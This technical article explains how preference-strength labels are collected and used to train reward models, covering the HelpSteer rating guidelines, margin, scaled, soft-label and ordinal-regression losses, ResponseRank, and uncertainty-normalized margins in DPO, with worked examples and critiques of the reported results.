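Two responses can also be tied because both fail. The HelpSteer preference scales have a separate option for this, "Neither response is valid". In an example from the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response gives 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but the right answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Neither response would help the user, so asking which is better makes little sense.

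Wang and colleagues let raters decline to choose only for serious failures. Raters still had to choose if both responses merely had room for improvement. The dataset records a refusal to choose as −100, which is a category label rather than a preference strength. If an analyst forgot to remove it before averaging, two votes of 1 and one of −100 would give an overall preference of about −33.

HelpSteer2-Preference excluded only these votes, so other raters' preferences could still count. HelpSteer3-Preference removed the whole pair if even one rater had chosen the option. The stricter rule keeps out dubious comparisons, but it probably removes more of the hard prompts, on which both models are likely to fail.

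Meta kept pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and these made up more than a third of its safety data. That makes sense if the chat model still often produces unsafe responses, since it can then learn which are less bad. A developer could also have raters compare every pair and separately mark any unacceptable response, to learn both which response is better and whether each is acceptable.

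### Writing the guidelines

A strength label is more useful when raters know which differences should count as large. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines rank four considerations: following the instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. When these conflict, the one higher on the list should win. The guidelines then describe each level:

- **Slightly better:** both responses follow the instructions and are correct to the same degree, and the difference is minor or a matter of taste.
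- **Better:** one response is clearly better, but the other may still be appropriate. This also covers a misleading response compared with one that is simply wrong.
- **Much better:** one response is correct or follows all the instructions and the other doesn't, or they differ greatly in readability.

One example shows how strictly raters should apply this. The prompt asks for a list of ways to increase oxygen emissions, with items marked by lower-case letters starting from D. The guidelines rate a response that uses "d", "e", "f" and "g" as much better than one that uses capitals and includes false statements about respiration.

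Another example, meant to illustrate "better", is less helpful. It compares two short, accurate paragraphs on renewable energy, and the sample explanation is only that "one could consider" the first one better because of its additional information. That sounds more like a slight preference than a clear one. Raters often learn more from examples than from definitions, so a mismatch like this can make the two levels harder to tell apart.

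For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues tied strength to the helpfulness scores that raters had already given each response on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Strength label | Difference in helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0 to 1 |
| Better | 1 to 2 |
| Much better | 2 or more |

The ranges overlap, so raters can still use their judgment to choose between two labels when the helpfulness scores differ by 1. The rule should make labels more consistent, but the strength label is no longer independent of the helpfulness scores. A close match between the two therefore shows only that raters followed the instructions.

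The newer guidelines also warn raters against comparing responses by counting mistakes. In their example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European soccer championship. One response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city, while the other names England and gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first, despite its two mistakes, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

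Raters for both datasets had to explain their preferences in writing. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference had little guidance and wrote about 100 words on average. Of their explanations, 7.6% never stated which response was better. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference had to write 10 to 50 words and begin with a standard sentence naming the better response and the strength of the preference. With a standard opening, a program can easily check whether the explanation matches the label. The word limit saves time but leaves less room for reasons.

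Guidelines also exclude some prompts from rating. HelpSteer3-Preference raters had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and tasks that called for more than 2,000 words. The dataset therefore provides little training signal for a reward model on how much worse a wrong dose of medicine is than a right one. Raters could search the internet to check facts but couldn't use language models.

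### How many raters should judge each pair?

Money spent on another rater for the same pair could have paid for a label on a new pair. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), five people answered each query in a 5% subset, which let the researchers estimate how often raters agreed without paying for five answers to every query. This is sensible if the developer mainly wants many different prompts and only needs to know how noisy the labels are overall.

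But it doesn't show which individual labels are wrong. For both HelpSteer preference datasets, Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to rate each pair independently, so they could set outliers aside and combine the rest. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English.

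Meta used three raters per pair to evaluate its finished models. Using five in earlier experiments hadn't significantly changed the results or the agreement between raters. An evaluation averages over thousands of prompts, so errors on single pairs matter less than they do when a developer wants to know the strength of preference for each pair.

Adding raters can also fail to reveal a tie if they are forced to choose. Suppose raters see no difference between two responses and mark one "slightly better" at random. Three raters will all pick the same side a quarter of the time. With five raters, at least three must pick the same side. Wang and colleagues keep only the three judgments closest together, so the pair would always enter the data as a slight preference. Averaging all five votes would avoid this in most cases, but would give careless raters more influence.

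### Inferring strength without asking for it

A developer may be able to estimate preference strength from data the system already records. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, start from the observation that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. They also consider agreement between raters, assuming that a unanimous choice usually reflects a larger difference than a split vote.

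Response times are hard to compare directly. A slow reader may need longer for an obvious choice than a fast reader needs for a difficult one. Long or complicated texts also take more time, and a rater's pace may vary between sessions. ResponseRank therefore sorts the comparisons into groups in which these influences are similar, for example one group per rater, and ranks them by speed only within each group. It uses only the order of the times, so if an interruption stretches the slowest response in a group to ten minutes, the ranking doesn't change.

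The reward model then learns to give larger reward gaps to comparisons that rank higher. A shortened version of an example by Kaufmann and colleagues shows how this works. One rater makes three choices, and two reward models give the chosen responses these leads over the rejected ones:

| Choice | Response time | Reward gap, model X | Reward gap, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 | 0.5 |
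| 2 | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 | 1.7 |

Both models pick the right winner every time, and their gaps are the same three numbers. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss therefore can't distinguish between them. ResponseRank adds an artificial entry with a gap of 0 at the bottom of the ranking and calculates how probable the full order is under each model. The probability that a comparison with gap s takes the next place is

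P(next) = e^s / (sum of e^gap over all entries not yet placed)

For model X, the three steps have probabilities of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.62, which multiply to 0.16. For model Y, the product is only 0.04, because model Y gives the largest gap to the slowest choice. Training raises this probability, so it favors model X. The artificial entry trains the model to score the chosen response higher, because a negative gap would tend to put the comparison below 0 and make the correct order less likely. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer can include pairs that have no strength information.

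Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with simulated response times, where they knew the true strength of every preference. ResponseRank matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry method using 61% to 83% of the data. It did notably worse when they shuffled the response times, which indicates that the times were helping. But the simulations assumed that stronger preferences produce faster choices, so they show that the method can use this pattern, not that real raters exhibit it.

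The more informative test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot responses. Four raters judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with different signals of strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how well reward models identify the better response:

| Signal of strength | Result compared with ordinary Bradley-Terry training |
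|---|---|
| Agreement between the four raters | 3.0 percentage points better |
| Slight or clear, as the rater stated | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Performed poorly |

Response times may have failed because MultiPref's raters, besides choosing a response, also stated the strength of their preference, judged separate qualities and gave reasons, all of which took time. Grouping the comparisons by rater and by text length didn't remove the problem. Response times might work better for a plain binary choice, but the developer would need a timer that starts when the responses appear and stops at the click.

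With rater agreement, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary method's final score. But agreement costs nothing extra only if the developer has already paid several raters to judge each pair. Raters can also agree about a trivial difference, as with the misspelled recipe.

Asking annotators how strong their preference is may still be useful, despite the weak result for stated strength. MultiPref offered only two levels, and ResponseRank could learn only from groups that contained both. Because one level was more common than the other, this left fewer usable comparisons. A scale with more levels might do better. Kaufmann and colleagues also discarded ties, which could have served as evidence of small differences, and they haven't yet used these reward models to train a language model.

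Another approach measures preference strength without fixed labels. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a language model receives two pairs of responses, each with the preferred response marked, and judges which preference is stronger. In one sample pair, the prompt asks for a poem about dogs and the rejected poem is plainly about a cat, so the preference is strong. This avoids the need to define "slightly", but a human rater would have to read four responses for each judgment.

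## Training a reward model on strength labels

Once raters have recorded how much better one response is than the other, the developer has to decide how to use that information in the reward model's loss. The simplest choice is to discard it. Otherwise, the developer can subtract a margin from the reward gap, multiply the loss by a weight, or turn the label into a probability. All of these options keep the same winner for each pair, but they differ in how hard training pushes the two scores apart and whether it stops at a finite gap.

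### Four losses for one pair

Suppose a rater marks one response "significantly better" than another, and the reward model currently scores it 1 point higher. How much the next update changes this gap depends on the gradient, which is how much the loss falls per extra unit of gap. In the formulas below, g is the reward gap and σ(g) is 1 / (1 + e^−g), the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers the chosen response.

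If the developer discards the strength label, the loss is −log σ(g), and its gradient with respect to the gap g has magnitude 1 − σ(g). At a gap of 1, the magnitude is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. The gradient would be the same if the rater had picked the weakest label.

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m, which was larger for stronger labels:

loss = −log σ(g − m)

Subtracting a margin of 3 turns a reward gap of 1 into −2, which raises the gradient to 1 − σ(−2) = 0.88. The gradient shrinks gradually as the gap grows and is still 0.5 when the gap equals the margin, so the loss doesn't strictly require a gap of 3.

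For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues moved m outside the logarithm and called the result Scaled Bradley-Terry:

loss = −m · log σ(g)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so the gradient for the top label is 3 × 0.27 = 0.81. Including the pair three times in the dataset would have the same effect. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to learn more from clear differences without assuming that the scores must differ by at least m. Multiplying all the weights by 10 would mostly act like a higher learning rate, whereas multiplying all the margins by 10 would train the model to produce much larger differences in score.

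A soft label replaces the certainty that the chosen response is better with a probability p:

loss = −p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values of p, the target probability, for four strength labels. The gradient is p − σ(g), where g is the difference in reward between the two responses. When g is 1, the gradient for the top label is 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22.

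At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight have nearly the same effect. They come apart at other gaps:

| Loss for the top label | Gradient at a gap of −3 | At 1 | At 4 | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label discarded | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | None |
| Margin of 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.27 | None |
| Weight of 3 | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | None |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 2.9 |

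At a gap of 4, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chosen response a 98% chance of winning. The margin loss still has as large a gradient there as the plain loss has at a gap of 1, while the scaled loss's gradient is close to zero. The soft label's gradient is negative, so training moves the scores closer together. That gradient is zero where σ(g) = 0.95, at a gap of log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. For the other three soft labels, it is zero at gaps of 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so the developer's choice of probabilities sets a target gap for every label.

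The column for a gap of −3 covers the case where a rater clicks the wrong response and marks it "significantly better", while the model correctly scores the other response 3 points higher. Training on that label shrinks the correct gap. A margin can't raise the gradient above 1, but a weight of 3 triples the mistake's gradient. The scaled loss is therefore better suited to data in which several raters have confirmed the strong labels, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, than to data with one rater per pair.

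The losses also treat weak labels differently. If the label in the example were "slightly better", the gradient at a gap of 1 would be 0.50 with a margin of 1, 0.27 with a weight of 1, and 0.02 with a soft label of 0.75. The soft label gives the smallest gradient overall but distinguishes most sharply between a strong and a slight preference.

### Where a soft label comes from

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that people prefer one response to another. If seven of ten raters choose A, the estimate is 0.7. A strength label from one rater instead records how much better that rater thinks one response is. In the earlier example of a recipe with and without a spelling mistake, nearly everyone would prefer the clean version, but most would call it only slightly better. Converting "slightly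 better" to a soft label of 0.75 would train the reward model to predict that a quarter of people prefer the version with the mistake.

A developer with several raters per pair can use the share of raters who preferred each response as the target probability, instead of deriving it from strength labels, although three raters allow only four possible shares. With one rater per pair, converting strength labels to probabilities requires a guess about how strength relates to agreement. The guess will be wrong for pairs with small but obvious differences, because raters would call the preference slight but nearly all agree on it.

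Soft labels may be more useful for protecting a reward model from bad data than for teaching it fine distinctions. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), they didn't help the reward model tell similar responses apart on ambiguous pairs, while a margin helped slightly, so the researchers added an adaptive margin to the loss for all their data. Soft labels did reduce how much the model learned from incorrect and ambiguous preferences, which is consistent with the limit they place on the gap between the two responses' rewards.

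### What a reward gap means afterwards

Under the plain loss, a reward gap reflects the share of raters who prefer A. If that share is 90%, the best-fitting gap is log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. The other losses break this link. Suppose that nine of ten raters mark A "significantly better" and the tenth marks B "slightly better". Each loss then settles where the pushes from the two sides cancel:

| Loss | Best-fitting gap in favor of A | Bradley-Terry probability for that gap |
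|---|---|---|
| Labels discarded | 2.2 | 90% |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | 5.1 | 99.4% |
| Weights of 3 and 1 | 3.3 | 96% |
| Soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75 | 2.0 | 88% |

The developer may want a larger gap, since nine raters felt strongly and one barely cared. But the larger gap no longer predicts how many people would choose A. It also doesn't measure quality in a fixed unit, because different margins would have produced a different gap from the same ten labels.

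The choice of margins matters little for rejection sampling as long as the order of the scores stays the same, but it can affect how the language model learns with PPO.

### Meta's test of the margin

Touvron and colleagues trained the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model with no margin, with small margins and with large ones. They then measured how often it scored the chosen response higher on held-out pairs:

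| Margins, from strongest to weakest label | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small: 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Small margins improved accuracy on every label. Large margins added a little more on the three stronger labels, but accuracy on the weakest label was slightly lower than with no margin, probably because large margins concentrate training on the strongly labeled pairs. When the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, a pair with the top label has a gradient of 0.88, while a pair with the lowest label has a margin of 0, so its gradient stays at 0.27.

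All these differences are small. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of its 14 weekly batches for testing. Even if all 14,000 had been helpfulness comparisons, chance would typically move an average accuracy of 63% by about 0.4 points. The three models judged the same pairs, so comparisons between them are more precise than that. Still, the 1.6-point gain on the top label is much better evidence of a real difference than the 0.2-point drop on the lowest one.

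Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. On that view, the gain on the top label is worth a small loss elsewhere. But as the chat model improved, raters used the top label less often, so the gain applied to a shrinking share of the data.

The margin also moved the scores of test responses toward two extremes, where they had been spread more evenly without it, and large margins made the split more pronounced. This happens because, with a margin of 3, the gradient keeps pushing scores apart long after the model ranks the preferred response higher. Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift, and they suggest work on calibrating the scores. Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth version of the chat model and added PPO after that, so the size of the scores became important late in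 the project.

In a separate check, three raters scored the quality of each answer on a seven-point scale, and the answers they rated higher also received higher rewards on average. That check didn't compare reward models trained with and without a margin, so it can't show whether the drift did any harm.

For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin from the loss because the improvement shrank as the dataset grew. One plausible explanation is that win rates in a large dataset contain some of the same information. If responses with one kind of error lose 95% of their comparisons and responses with another kind lose 60%, a reward model trained without strength labels will still learn a larger gap for the first kind. Meta also trained only on pairs with the two strongest labels, so a margin could have distinguished only "significantly better" from "better".

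Meta's decision is weak evidence about small datasets, because Llama 2 had more than a million comparisons, while HelpSteer2-Preference has 6,766 training pairs. On those pairs, Wang and colleagues got better results from the scaled loss than from the margin loss or the plain loss.

### Learning the boundaries between labels

A developer who uses margins, weights or soft labels in the loss function has to choose their values by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to choose them, because none of these losses is based on a model of how raters pick a label. They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

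The method assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap g with some random error. If the perceived gap is close to zero, the rater sees no real difference. If it is a little higher, the rater picks "slightly better", and so on. The boundaries between these ranges are called cut-points, and training fits them together with the rewards. If c is the cut-point just above a label, the probability of that label or a lower one is σ(c − g). The probability of exactly that label is this value minus the corresponding value for the next label down.

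Take a scale with seven outcomes, from "B much better" to "A much better", and cut-points at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If A leads by a gap of 1, the model predicts:

| Label | Range of the sensed gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | Below −3 | 1.8% |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| No preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
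| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% |
| A much better | Above 3 | 11.9% |

For example, when the gap is 1, the probability of "A better" is σ(3 − 1) − σ(1.5 − 1) = 0.881 − 0.622 = 0.258. This is the most likely label, even though the gap lies in the range for "slightly better", because the range for "better" is wider. Afsharrad and colleagues treat picking the range that contains the gap as equivalent to picking the most probable label, but the two rules give different predictions here.

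The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the rater chose. For "A much better", that is −log 0.119, or 2.13, which is exactly the margin loss with a margin of 3. The two losses differ for the weaker labels. A margin of 0.5 for "slightly better" would reward the model for any gap well above 0.5, in effect treating the label as "at least slightly better". Ordinal regression also has an upper cut-point, so with the cut-points above, "slightly better" fits best at a gap of 1. At a gap of 4 its gradient is −0.89, which strongly pushes the scores closer together.

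The learned cut-points still depend partly on how strongly the developer penalizes large ones. If every training pair already falls in the right range, doubling all the rewards and cut-points lowers the loss further, because the random error stays the same size and so matters less. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the best solution is then infinitely large, and in their experiments the cut-points did keep growing. They add the penalty to stop this. The best penalty strength varied by model and dataset, so the final cut-points aren't a pure measurement of how raters use the scale.

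They also compare three versions of the method. One makes the cut-points symmetric, so that "A better" and "B better" require gaps of the same size in opposite directions. Another learns all six cut-points separately. The third, called "all-threshold", drops the probabilities and adds a penalty for every cut-point on the wrong side of the gap, so a prediction three labels off gets a larger penalty than a prediction one label off.

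### How well ordinal regression works

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 preferences, using each loss in turn. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs with a known better response, and on RM-Bench, which reports separate results for easy, normal and hard comparisons. Averaging their results over the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

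| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric cut-points | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Ordinal, separate cut-points | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% |

The symmetric version did best on average and scored highest in seven of the twelve comparisons, which covered three language models (Mistral, Llama and Zephyr). On RM-Bench, the margin loss scored highest for Mistral trained on HelpSteer3, with 62.0% against 60.1% for the symmetric version. For Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the margin loss scored 65.7% on RM-Bench, above the symmetric version's 65.1% but 0.1 points below the all-threshold loss. On RewardBench, the scaled loss scored highest for Mistral on both datasets, and the soft label scored highest for Zephyr on HelpSteer2.

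Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these wins may be luck. When Afsharrad and colleagues retrained one model with slightly altered labels in the same paper, its RewardBench score varied between 80.8% and 84.6%, and the most heavily altered labels gave the highest score. A lead of one or two points in a single comparison is therefore weak evidence, although the average over twelve comparisons is somewhat more reliable.

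These comparisons also leave out the plain loss, which ignores strength labels, so they can't show whether using the labels helps. Afsharrad and colleagues make that comparison separately for Llama trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the plain loss produced 433 errors and the symmetric ordinal loss produced 282. In these errors, the plain model scored the worse response higher by an average of 3.8 points, and the ordinal model by 0.5.

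The reduction in errors is substantial, though it comes from only one run of each model. The smaller size of the errors is harder to interpret, because the penalty on cut-points keeps all of the ordinal model's rewards small, including the correct ones, while nothing similar limits the plain model's rewards. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap between responses.

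### Can the model predict the strength label?

An ordinal model can predict both which response raters prefer and how strongly they prefer it. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric version predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time. It came within one level on 72.5% of pairs and within two levels on 92.9%.

There are seven possible labels, so random guessing would be right 14% of the time. Answering "no preference" for every pair is a tougher benchmark. On HelpSteer2, that would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one level for about 55%. The model beats this benchmark, but not by much on exact labels. It did far better on its training data, where it got 60.2% of labels exactly right, so much of what it learned about strength didn't carry over to new pairs.

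"No preference" is also a problem here, because it comes from forced choices that canceled out. Ordinal regression treats these pairs as having a small reward gap, but raters may have split on some of them because their tastes differed.

Afsharrad and colleagues tried to reach the same accuracy by training models with margins, weights or soft labels and then fitting the cut-points. The best of these models predicted only 16.1% of labels exactly. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn its cut-points and rewards together. But all three models did worse than always answering "no preference", which suggests that fitting the cut-points afterwards worked badly. The comparison is therefore a weak test of that conclusion.

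The model did better on HelpSteer3, where it predicted about 55% of validation labels exactly and 85% to within one level. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many training pairs as HelpSteer2. Only about 6% of its pairs average to no preference, so the model less often has to predict a label that reflects disagreement.

### Do exact strength labels matter?

Afsharrad and colleagues also simulated raters who use the scale inaccurately. They moved HelpSteer2 labels one level up or down at random for a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the training pairs. Even when they moved every label, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% with the original labels. Its RM-Bench score fell only from 65.4% to 64.7%.

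They call this "systematic shift noise" and conclude that the learned cut-points absorb consistent mistakes by raters. But the direction of each shift was random, so the changes mostly canceled out across the dataset. The experiment didn't test what happens when a group of raters always exaggerates, which would move every label away from zero.

Moving a label by one level can change "slightly better" to "no preference", but it cannot turn a preference for A into a preference for B. The winners therefore mostly stayed the same, while most of the exact strengths changed. Since accuracy hardly changed, performance on the benchmarks seems to depend mainly on which response raters preferred and roughly how strongly. A developer with a limited budget might gain more by checking that raters choose the right response than by training them to distinguish "better" from "much better".

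Completely random labels lowered accuracy more, because they often reversed which response was preferred. RewardBench accuracy fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2% when all were.

### A large gap or consistent raters?

All these losses assume that raters' judgments are equally noisy for every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, drop this assumption and give each prompt its own noise level q:

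P(A preferred to B) = σ(g / q)

A wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and a noise level of 1, and also with a gap of 3 and a noise level of 3. Binary choices can't distinguish these cases, however many raters there are, because only the ratio of gap to noise affects how often A wins. The plain loss sets q to 1 for every prompt, so it gives the same reward gap to a large difference that raters judge erratically and a small one that they judge consistently.

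Strength labels can separate the two cases if raters use the labels in the same way for every prompt. With the cut-points from the earlier example, the two cases produce very different answers:

| | Gap of 1, noise of 1 | Gap of 3, noise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who would choose A | 73% | 73% |
| Raters who mark A "much better" | 12% | 50% |
| Raters who mark B "much better" | 2% | 12% |

Strong labels in both directions suggest a large gap between the two responses and a lot of noise, while mostly weak labels suggest a small gap and little noise. This inference works only if "much better" means the same size of gap for a poem as for a unit conversion. If raters use strong labels more readily for some prompts than for others, that difference is again indistinguishable from noise.

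Khorasani and colleagues prove exactly when known margins can determine a prompt's noise level. In the expression (g − m) / q, g is the gap, m is the margin and q is the noise level. If its value is 1 at a margin of 1 and 0 at a margin of 3 for the same pair, the gap must be 3 and the noise level 2. One comparison isn't enough, because many combinations of gap and noise would fit it.

Comparisons between three responses can also be enough to find the noise level. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by a margin of 2, no set of quality scores fits all three margins, and the mismatch shows the noise level. If the margins are instead 1, 1 and 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit them exactly, and the noise level remains unknown.

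Existing datasets almost never meet this condition. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of the 6,765 training prompts that Khorasani and colleagues used have only one pair of responses, and none meets it. In HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts do. Even for those 12, the theorem assumes that the values of (g − m) / q are known, but a dataset contains only raters' labels. To measure noise for each prompt, a developer would have to collect several comparisons per prompt.

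### Training with a learned noise level

Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate the noise level from features that prompts share. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO calculates a response's implicit reward from how much more likely the model is to write it than before training. The difference between two responses' implicit rewards is then used in the same Bradley-Terry loss.

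Their method has three stages:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five temporary language models, each on four groups, using fixed margins of 1, 2 and 3 for the three strength labels.
2. Use each temporary model to calculate reward gaps for the group it hasn't seen. A small network then learns to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from each prompt. Prompts whose gaps fall short of the margin tend to get a larger scale.
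3. Freeze this network and train the final language model, with the predicted scale in place of q.

The final loss can combine the margin and the scale in two ways. If it divides the gap by the scale before subtracting the margin, a prompt with a scale of 2 and a margin of 3 needs a gap of 6 to reach the margin. If it subtracts the margin before dividing, a gap of 3 is enough, and the scale only changes the size of the gradient. At a gap of 3, the gradient is 0.25 for a scale of 2 and 1 for a scale of 0.5, so noisy prompts have less influence.

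The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so longer responses can distort the gaps. The strongest version of the method therefore divides each response's reward by its length and subtracts the margin before applying the scale.

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. A separate reward model then compared their answers to 800 new prompts with those of a model of the same size trained with ordinary DPO. A win rate of 50% means no improvement:

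| Training method | Win rate, 1 billion parameters | Win rate, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with fixed margins | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned scale | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length adjustment | Not tested | 56.6% |
| Margins, learned scale and length adjustment | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| SimPO, which ignores strength labels | 51.2% | 58.9% |

Fixed margins alone made no clear difference for the small model and helped the larger one modestly. SimPO, which adjusts for length and uses the same margin for every pair, beat fixed margins on the larger model without using strength labels. The full method did much better than both fixed margins and SimPO. On the same prompts, the larger model with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time against a version with margins and the length adjustment but a constant scale.

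The results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, were similar. GPT-4.1 compared the larger models' answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, the full method won 21.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the constant scale, 16.4% for ordinary DPO and 15.7% for DPO with fixed margins. This makes it less likely that the gains came only from the first judge's biases.

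It's less clear how much the strength labels contributed. Khorasani and colleagues didn't report a version that kept the learned scale and the length adjustment but dropped the margins, so the method might work nearly as well without them. In a smaller test on HelpSteer2, they halved the margins or increased them by 50%, and the win rate fell from 60.3% to about 54% in both cases. But the test had only 224 prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

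Khorasani and colleagues say that the learned scale could reflect a difficult task, an unclear prompt or a mistake by the temporary models rather than disagreement between raters. They used one training seed for the main comparisons. Training the five temporary models takes extra compute, though a developer can reuse them when trying other settings on the same data.

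## Writing per-attribute scales and combining the scores

Per-attribute ratings are already numbers, so a developer can train on them without first choosing a margin for each label. But the developer still has to decide what each scale measures, describe its points to raters, and later decide how much each score should count. The HelpSteer guidelines are a useful example because NVIDIA published both the original version and a revised one for HelpSteer2, so readers can see their strengths and their mistakes.

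### Choosing the attributes

Wang and colleagues chose HelpSteer's attributes after working with Open Assistant, an earlier dataset in which volunteers rated responses for quality, creativity and humor. The responses the team got using that dataset were mostly helpful but sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, too simple or too wordy. HelpSteer's attributes of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity correspond to these problems, and helpfulness is the overall rating.

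Basing scales on observed failures is sensible because raters then spend their time on differences that matter. The Open Assistant scales were less useful for this. Creativity's correlation with quality was only 0.34, and humor's was −0.10. Humor can improve a story, but it doesn't help a user who wants a document classified.

A list of failures can also go out of date. The average coherence score rose from 3.30 out of 4 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2 because stronger models wrote the newer responses. When nearly every response gets a 4, raters spend time on scores that do little to help distinguish better responses from worse ones.

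### What the anchors describe

In paraphrase, the lowest, middle and highest anchors on the five scales are:

| Attribute | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Entirely false or irrelevant, or the task isn't attempted | Right and wrong information mixed; may lack details or include minor hallucinations | No false information and no necessary detail missing |
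| Coherence | Incomprehensible | A little unclear, with some contradictions or confusing statements | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Children can understand it | People who finished high school can probably understand it | An expert could have written it, in a profession's technical language |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Average length for the request | Particularly long or detailed for the request |

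Much of this is worth copying. The anchors describe what a rater would find in the response, so they are easier to apply than words such as "good" and "fair". The middle of the verbosity scale is the ordinary case, so raters can report either too little detail or too much.

Worked examples show raters that a response can score low on one attribute and high on another. In one from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a user asks how to prevent and treat eczema, and the response blames a tainted soul. It gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because the explanation is wrong but easy to follow.

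### Scales that combine two questions

The correctness scale covers both accuracy and completeness. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and its population. One response gives only the capital, and another gives the capital but adds a wrong population. The first is accurate but omits half the answer, more than the "small amount" of missing information that the anchor for 3 allows. The second mixes right and wrong information. A rater could reasonably give both a 2, although a user can see that the first is incomplete and may well believe the second. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to penalize the two failures equally.

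Coherence has a similar problem, because its definition rules out repetition but none of its anchors mention it. The top anchor for verbosity covers length from either repetition or useful detail. If a response makes the same clear point three times, a rater who remembers the definition of coherence will lower its coherence score, while one who checks only the anchors may give it a 4. Both will probably raise its verbosity score.

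The complexity scale's anchors for 0, 1 and 2 describe who could understand the response, while those for 3 and 4 mainly describe who could have written it. A tax lawyer's plain-language explanation of a new rule might deserve a 2 by the first standard and a 4 by the second. An expert could have written almost any response, so raters have to rely on the anchor's mention of technical vocabulary.

For the second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the anchors almost unchanged but added check boxes. Under correctness, raters could mark incorrect information, irrelevant information or missing key information. Under coherence, they could mark repetitions, changes of style and contradictions. They also rated their confidence in their correctness score on a three-point scale. The check boxes would give the two answers about Australia different labels even if their scores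 were the same.

Such additions can easily go wrong, as with one box that the guidelines define in two conflicting ways. The overview defines it as a response that fails to address a false premise in the prompt, but the detailed instructions define it as an instruction based on a false premise. If a user asks why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and the response explains that it isn't, a rater following the overview leaves the box empty, while a rater following the detailed instructions ticks it. A count of ticked boxes would then mix good responses with bad ones.

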